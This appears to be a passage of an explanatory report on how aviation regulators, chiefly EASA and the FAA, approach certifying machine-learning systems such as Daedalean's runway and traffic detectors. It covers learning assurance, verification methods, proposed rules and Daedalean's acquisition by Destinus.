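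Average error can hide a dangerous weakness. If one approach in a hundred is to a wet runway and the network fails on half of those, its overall error rises by only half a percentage point. Cima and colleagues say developers should calculate the average separately for different operating conditions. This works for conditions developers can name, but each one needs its own large sample. Supporting a claim about wet runways with *ε* = 0.01 would again take about 72,500 independent wet-runway examples.

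In a May 2020 talk described in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Certifying Neural Networks for Autonomous Flight*, David Haber of Daedalean asked how to test edge cases when the number of possible inputs is infinite. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) states that no finite test dataset can certify correct behaviour over a large input space. The statistical reply is that aviation already accepts small failure probabilities for other equipment, so a network does not have to be right on every input. This argument is reasonable for rare, scattered failures but weaker for a repeatable fault, which every aircraft with the same network would share.

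### Searching for failures, and proving their absence

*Formal and Practical Elements* uses a statistical verifier, a program that chooses its own test cases, to look for such faults. The program runs the network on simulated approaches and builds a simple model of where the network succeeds and fails. It uses this model to select the next cases, concentrating on likely failures and on the boundary between success and failure. Finally, it weights the failing region by how often the aircraft would encounter those conditions, which gives a failure probability.

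The demonstration varied only distance from the runway and approach angle. The engineers required at most 10<sup>−4</sup> failures per approach and stopped the program early, after 33 rounds, to show what to do when a system falls short. The estimated failure rate was 5.8 × 10<sup>−3</sup>, or 58 times the limit. They suggested using the detector only within 2 nautical miles, where it would meet the requirement. Under their assumed distribution of distances, this excludes about 18 percent of cases. Developers could also improve the network after learning the general characteristics of the failures, but without seeing the failing test images.

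The method makes better use of each test than random sampling, and its map of failures is more informative than an average. But the result depends on how realistic the simulator is and which conditions the engineers vary. The proposed check on the simulator is to fly a small set of the selected cases. A two-parameter example that stopped early illustrates the procedure but is not evidence that the landing system is safe.

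Formal verification is meant to give a proof instead of a probability. Clavière, of Collins Aerospace, presents a method that repeatedly divides the input space into smaller regions and proves a limit on the network's error in each. It applies to functions with a few well-defined, bounded inputs. Collins Aerospace (2023) also worked with EASA on the ForMuLA project, which proposed formal methods as a future means of compliance. Its industrial example was a network that estimates how much longer a component will last.

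Christensen and colleagues use a different method to reach zero error in simplified collision-avoidance systems. They start with a large table that gives the correct advice for each combination of inputs, and train networks to reproduce it in less memory. They then check the networks against every entry in the table and store the entries the networks get wrong, so that the system looks those up instead. The networks reproduced 99.65 percent of the horizontal system's entries and 97.77 percent of the vertical system's. The guarantee covers only the points in the table, not the values between them.

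Neither approach carries over easily to runway detection. A collision-avoidance table is a complete specification, but nobody can write down the correct answer for every possible camera image. *Formal and Practical Elements* notes that formal verifiers cannot yet handle aerospace vision models of realistic size, and that most consider small changes to individual pixels. They can show that slight sensor noise will not change where the runway is detected, but they do not cover larger changes, such as those in brightness or scale.

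## How regulators, standards bodies and researchers received the report

EASA said in 2020 that it would turn the project's results into general guidance, and it has largely done so. The W-shaped process became part of the agency's guidance on machine learning. That guidance became the starting point for its first proposed rules on AI, but getting a product approved has taken much longer.

### From one project to general guidance

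When EASA published CoDANN I, it wrote that the W-shaped cycle would be a "key enabler" for approving machine learning in safety-critical applications. EASA and Daedalean then produced CoDANN II, a 136-page report with a shorter public version, under a second ten-month contract. They wanted to cover topics the first project had left out, develop learning assurance further, and discuss the other building blocks of EASA's roadmap.

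EASA described the first project more boldly as the second began. In 2020 it stressed that the project rested on certain assumptions and a single use case. When it announced CoDANN II, EASA (2021) said the first project had shown that using neural networks in safety-critical applications was feasible. But no network had yet completed the whole process and been approved, so this could only mean that the partners had found no obstacle in principle.

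In April 2021, a month before CoDANN II came out, EASA opened a consultation on draft guidance for Level 1 applications, which assist a human. The draft drew on findings from both CoDANN projects. Aviation Today (2021) reported that the draft presents generalization as the main challenge, because an applicant has to guarantee that a model trained on sampled data will perform adequately on data it was not trained on. EASA also conceded in the draft that applicants "may not always be able to open the 'AI black box'" far enough, in which case they would have to limit the risk in other ways.

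The final version followed in December 2021 as a "concept paper". EASA wanted it to show applicants early what the agency was likely to expect of them, and to provide a baseline for later guidance on more autonomous systems. Issue 02, published in March 2024, added Level 2, in which humans and AI systems work as a team. Its author is Guillaume Soudain, who had led the CoDANN I project for the agency. Its worked examples include Daedalean's landing system, an automatic taxiing system from a project with Boeing, and software that predicts how fast aircraft will climb and descend. EASA notes that these examples apply the guidelines only partially.

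Issue 02 keeps the W-shaped process but initially excludes learned components at DAL A or B. Daedalean's traffic detector, at DAL C, falls within this limit, but the company's planned emergency landing system, at DAL B, does not. The limit is also a problem for the landing example in EASA's own guidance, because failures in that example could be hazardous, which normally calls for DAL B.

The concept paper can affect a particular applicant because EASA may refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document that settles a difficult point in one certification project. The paper is not a rule, and EASA says that following it does not guarantee approval. Daedalean reported on its website that EASA issued a Certification Review Item for the company's traffic detector in April 2022, and that the FAA issued its equivalent, an issue paper.

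### The proposed rules

EASA began turning the guidance into formal requirements on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. Under the agency's terms of reference, this work is based on Issue 02. The notice covers Levels 1 and 2 and, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data. EASA presents the notice as a response to the EU's AI Act, the general European law on AI. The agency has to bring the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation.

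Much of the proposal resembles CoDANN I. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that organisations would have to define the conditions in which a system operates and show that their data represents those conditions. They would also have to trace the data's origin, keep the datasets independent and control the quality of the labels. Systems could not learn during operation. EASA also intends to initially limit how critical an AI system's function may be.

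The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or trace how they reach a decision. It wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. Taken literally, this would exclude deep neural networks, however good the evidence from learning assurance. EASA's proposal is a compromise that requires explanations to help the crew recognise a system's limits and intervene, but not a complete account of the network's calculations.

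EASA's AI rules were still unfinished in September 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments on the proposal had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. Until both are complete, applicants will work from guidance and project-specific documents.

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The paper adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also covers Level 3 systems, which may operate with the human at a distance or absent. EASA (2026) calls it the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap.

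mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, describes a proposal that could soften the agency's assurance requirements. If an applicant shows that a system makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower the required assurance level by one step, though never where a failure could be catastrophic. Conventional assessment considers what happens when equipment fails and gives no credit for accidents it prevents. A traffic detector that sees gliders the pilot would have missed could benefit from the change, but its developer would need good evidence of how many collisions it prevents.

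### The FAA's trial

The FAA tested the W-shaped process through its joint project with Daedalean, which led to the study by Balduzzi and colleagues. According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), a reprint of the company's press release, the project aimed to evaluate whether the process could satisfy the intent of the FAA's certification and development assurance processes, and to assess whether a camera-based landing aid could serve as a backup if GPS failed.

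The partners chose a low-risk application. They treated the landing aid as Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment, an FAA category for devices that may make a small aircraft safer but that regulations don't require. A pilot who lost the guidance could still land by looking out of the window.

In March 2021 the team made eighteen approaches in Florida over two flights, with FAA members on board an aircraft supplied by Daedalean's partner Avidyne, a US avionics manufacturer. They flew to runways both in and outside the training data, and tested the system in fading daylight, on steep approaches and during sharp rolls. Van Dijk said that the system performed well and detected one unfamiliar runway from almost 5 kilometres away. The engineers required it to work at 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometres).

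This is good evidence that the network could recognise a runway it had not trained on, but very weak evidence that it was reliable. Even if all eighteen approaches had been flawless and independent, the true failure rate could have been as high as 15 percent per approach, at 95 percent confidence. They were not flawless, since the team also found the slow runway search and the wrong runway width that Balduzzi and colleagues describe.

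The FAA published the 140-page study in May 2022. Corentin Perret-Gentil, who led machine learning research at Daedalean, said that following the W-shaped process helps engineers assess a system's safety and support guarantees about its performance. His assessment is not independent, because Daedalean helped to design the process and its staff wrote the study. The press release says that the FAA may use the results in developing its certification policy, but publishing the study did not commit the agency to the process.

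### Objectives without agreed methods

EASA's guidance specifies what developers must demonstrate but often not how. For example, it requires a representative dataset but doesn't prescribe a test to determine whether one is representative. Competent teams could therefore use different methods without knowing in advance whether EASA would accept their evidence.

EASA acknowledged the gap in Issue 02 and expected to fill it with methods from research (particularly MLEAP, the machine learning approval project), discussions in certification projects, and industry standards.

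MLEAP studied generalization, the completeness and representativeness of data, and the robustness of models. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes these topics as "central to making AI assurance practicable". MLEAP found that few tools exist for checking completeness and representativeness, and this shortage is therefore a serious problem for the assurance process.

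The industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is the work of a joint committee of SAE in the United States (G-34) and EUROCAE in Europe (WG-114). It sets out a development life cycle for machine learning, including how to train, test and verify a model. The committee planned to release it in June 2026. A published standard would help applicants most if regulators recognised it as a means of compliance, as they do with DO-178C. EASA's September 2026 paper to the Asia-Pacific authorities lists the agency's guidance, research and proposed rules, but no recognised machine learning standard.

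Researchers have begun to develop their own methods. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, from the German Aerospace Center, deals with how to describe the conditions in which a network must work, a description EASA calls the operational design domain. Because nobody can trace a network's behaviour to individual requirements, developers use this description to check whether the network is at least operating within the limits they declared. The researchers tried their framework on PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress a large table of advice, and produced a more detailed description than earlier work on the same application.

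Collision avoidance is a favourable test for such a method because a few numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, describe each situation. Camera images are much harder to describe this way.

### Beyond supervised learning

Bas Gouverneur, who succeeded van Dijk as Daedalean's chief executive, called the framework "universal" in AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* and said it applies to any machine learning process. This overstates the work by the company and EASA, because CoDANN I covers only supervised learning and many of its checks depend on a fixed dataset with correct answers. A system that learns by trial and error in a simulator has no such dataset, so engineers would have to examine the simulated situations and the reward that guides the learning instead.

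EASA has responded by broadening the process in stages. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 keeps the W-shaped process, but its first half now covers scenarios and stored knowledge as well as data. The statistical argument of CoDANN I is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, because it needs known correct answers, and it may only become clear much later whether an action was good or bad.

Proposed Issue 03 would also allow ready-made models, including large language models, with strict limits on how critical their function can be. Learning assurance is hard to apply to these models because a company that buys a finished model may know little about its training data. The company can still test the model thoroughly for its own purpose, but it lacks the evidence from the first half of the W, so it has to rely more on the tests.

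### Learning from experience in service

Developers can return to earlier steps of the W while building a system, but the process was designed to end with a verified product. Machine learning teams usually keep collecting data after release, because real use exposes situations they missed. For example, a landing aid might perform badly at airports with an unusual type of lighting, and the obvious remedy is to collect images there and retrain the network.

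*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) extends the W-shaped development process with ideas from DevOps, a way of organising software work in which experience from operation feeds into the next version. Developers use information from service to re-evaluate the learned component and improve it with each iteration. The paper presents the extension as compatible with the work of the SAE and EUROCAE committee.

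A retrained network is a new function. It may handle the unusual lighting correctly but make new mistakes elsewhere, so the old test results no longer show how well it performs. An extended W therefore has to include a rule for how much verification to repeat. Requiring the full process for every small update will make airlines wait a long time for improvements, while requiring too little will gradually make the original approval meaningless.

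EASA's proposed rules allow this kind of iteration if the learning takes place offline and each new model goes through a controlled, documented change. Organisations would also have to monitor performance in service. In *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), Gouverneur described a similar arrangement, in which the company locks the trained network before installing it and can load an improved version later. Daedalean was not yet using data from customers' flights. Companies that want to use such data may meet resistance from the European Cockpit Association, which told Halldale that they should use pilots' data only with the pilots' collective consent.

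These proposals show that researchers find the W a useful starting point, and EASA's guidance gives them a practical reason to adopt it. The proposals are not evidence that regulators can rely on the process to tell a safe network from an unsafe one. A completed certification project would be a much better test of this.

### Daedalean's product and its new owner

Gouverneur told AOPA that no practical test of the new concepts had begun before Daedalean's certification project. That project aimed to certify PilotEye, which uses cameras and a neural network to warn pilots of other aircraft. Avidyne, which developed the product with Daedalean, applied for FAA approval in December 2021 and arranged for EASA to assess it at the same time, according to AIN (2022). The companies wanted a supplemental type certificate, which permits a modification to an existing aircraft design.

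Daedalean had hoped for approval of PilotEye in 2023. AIN (2025) reported in June that regulators had completed two of their four audits and that the company expected certification by the end of the year. These audits normally cover planning, development, verification and the final results, in that order, so the regulators still had to audit PilotEye's verification. CoDANN I had described the later verification steps in the least detail.

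AOPA wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation, and PilotEye does not appear to have been approved since. Daedalean's new owner, Destinus (2026), described the company's technology as "certified" in a January 2026 press release but named no certificate. Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that systems warning pilots of a runway overrun might be certified before traffic detection, so Daedalean may not be first.

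The FAA and EASA were assessing a new kind of product while working out what to require of it, and each was following the other's progress so that their requirements would match. The delay therefore does not show that learning assurance is unworkable, but six years after CoDANN I there was still no public example of a regulator accepting a complete set of evidence produced this way.

Van Dijk stepped down as chief executive in September 2024. eVTOL Insights' *Daedalean Announces Bas Gouverneur as New CEO* reports that he stayed on as executive chairman and led the company's relations with regulators, including EASA and the FAA. His successor, Bas Gouverneur, came from the Swiss aerospace and defence company RUAG, where he had been chief technology officer.

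Destinus, a European maker of military drones and missiles, agreed to buy Daedalean in August 2025. AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Acquires AI Pioneer Daedalean* (2025) reported that the buyer would prioritize uncrewed aircraft. On 5 January 2026, Destinus announced that it had completed the purchase, valued at 180 million Swiss francs (about 225 million dollars). It plans to use Daedalean's technology to navigate without satellite signals, guide interceptors and cruise missiles, and coordinate swarms of drones. Gouverneur became its chief military program officer. The announcement does not mention a role for van Dijk.

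Destinus says Daedalean's civil work will continue. Gouverneur had already told Scerri that military customers who do not need certification are good for testing the technology, and that the lessons feed back into the certified products. Military work could bring Daedalean more money and flight experience. It also lets the company sell its technology without finishing the civil approval process it helped EASA design.
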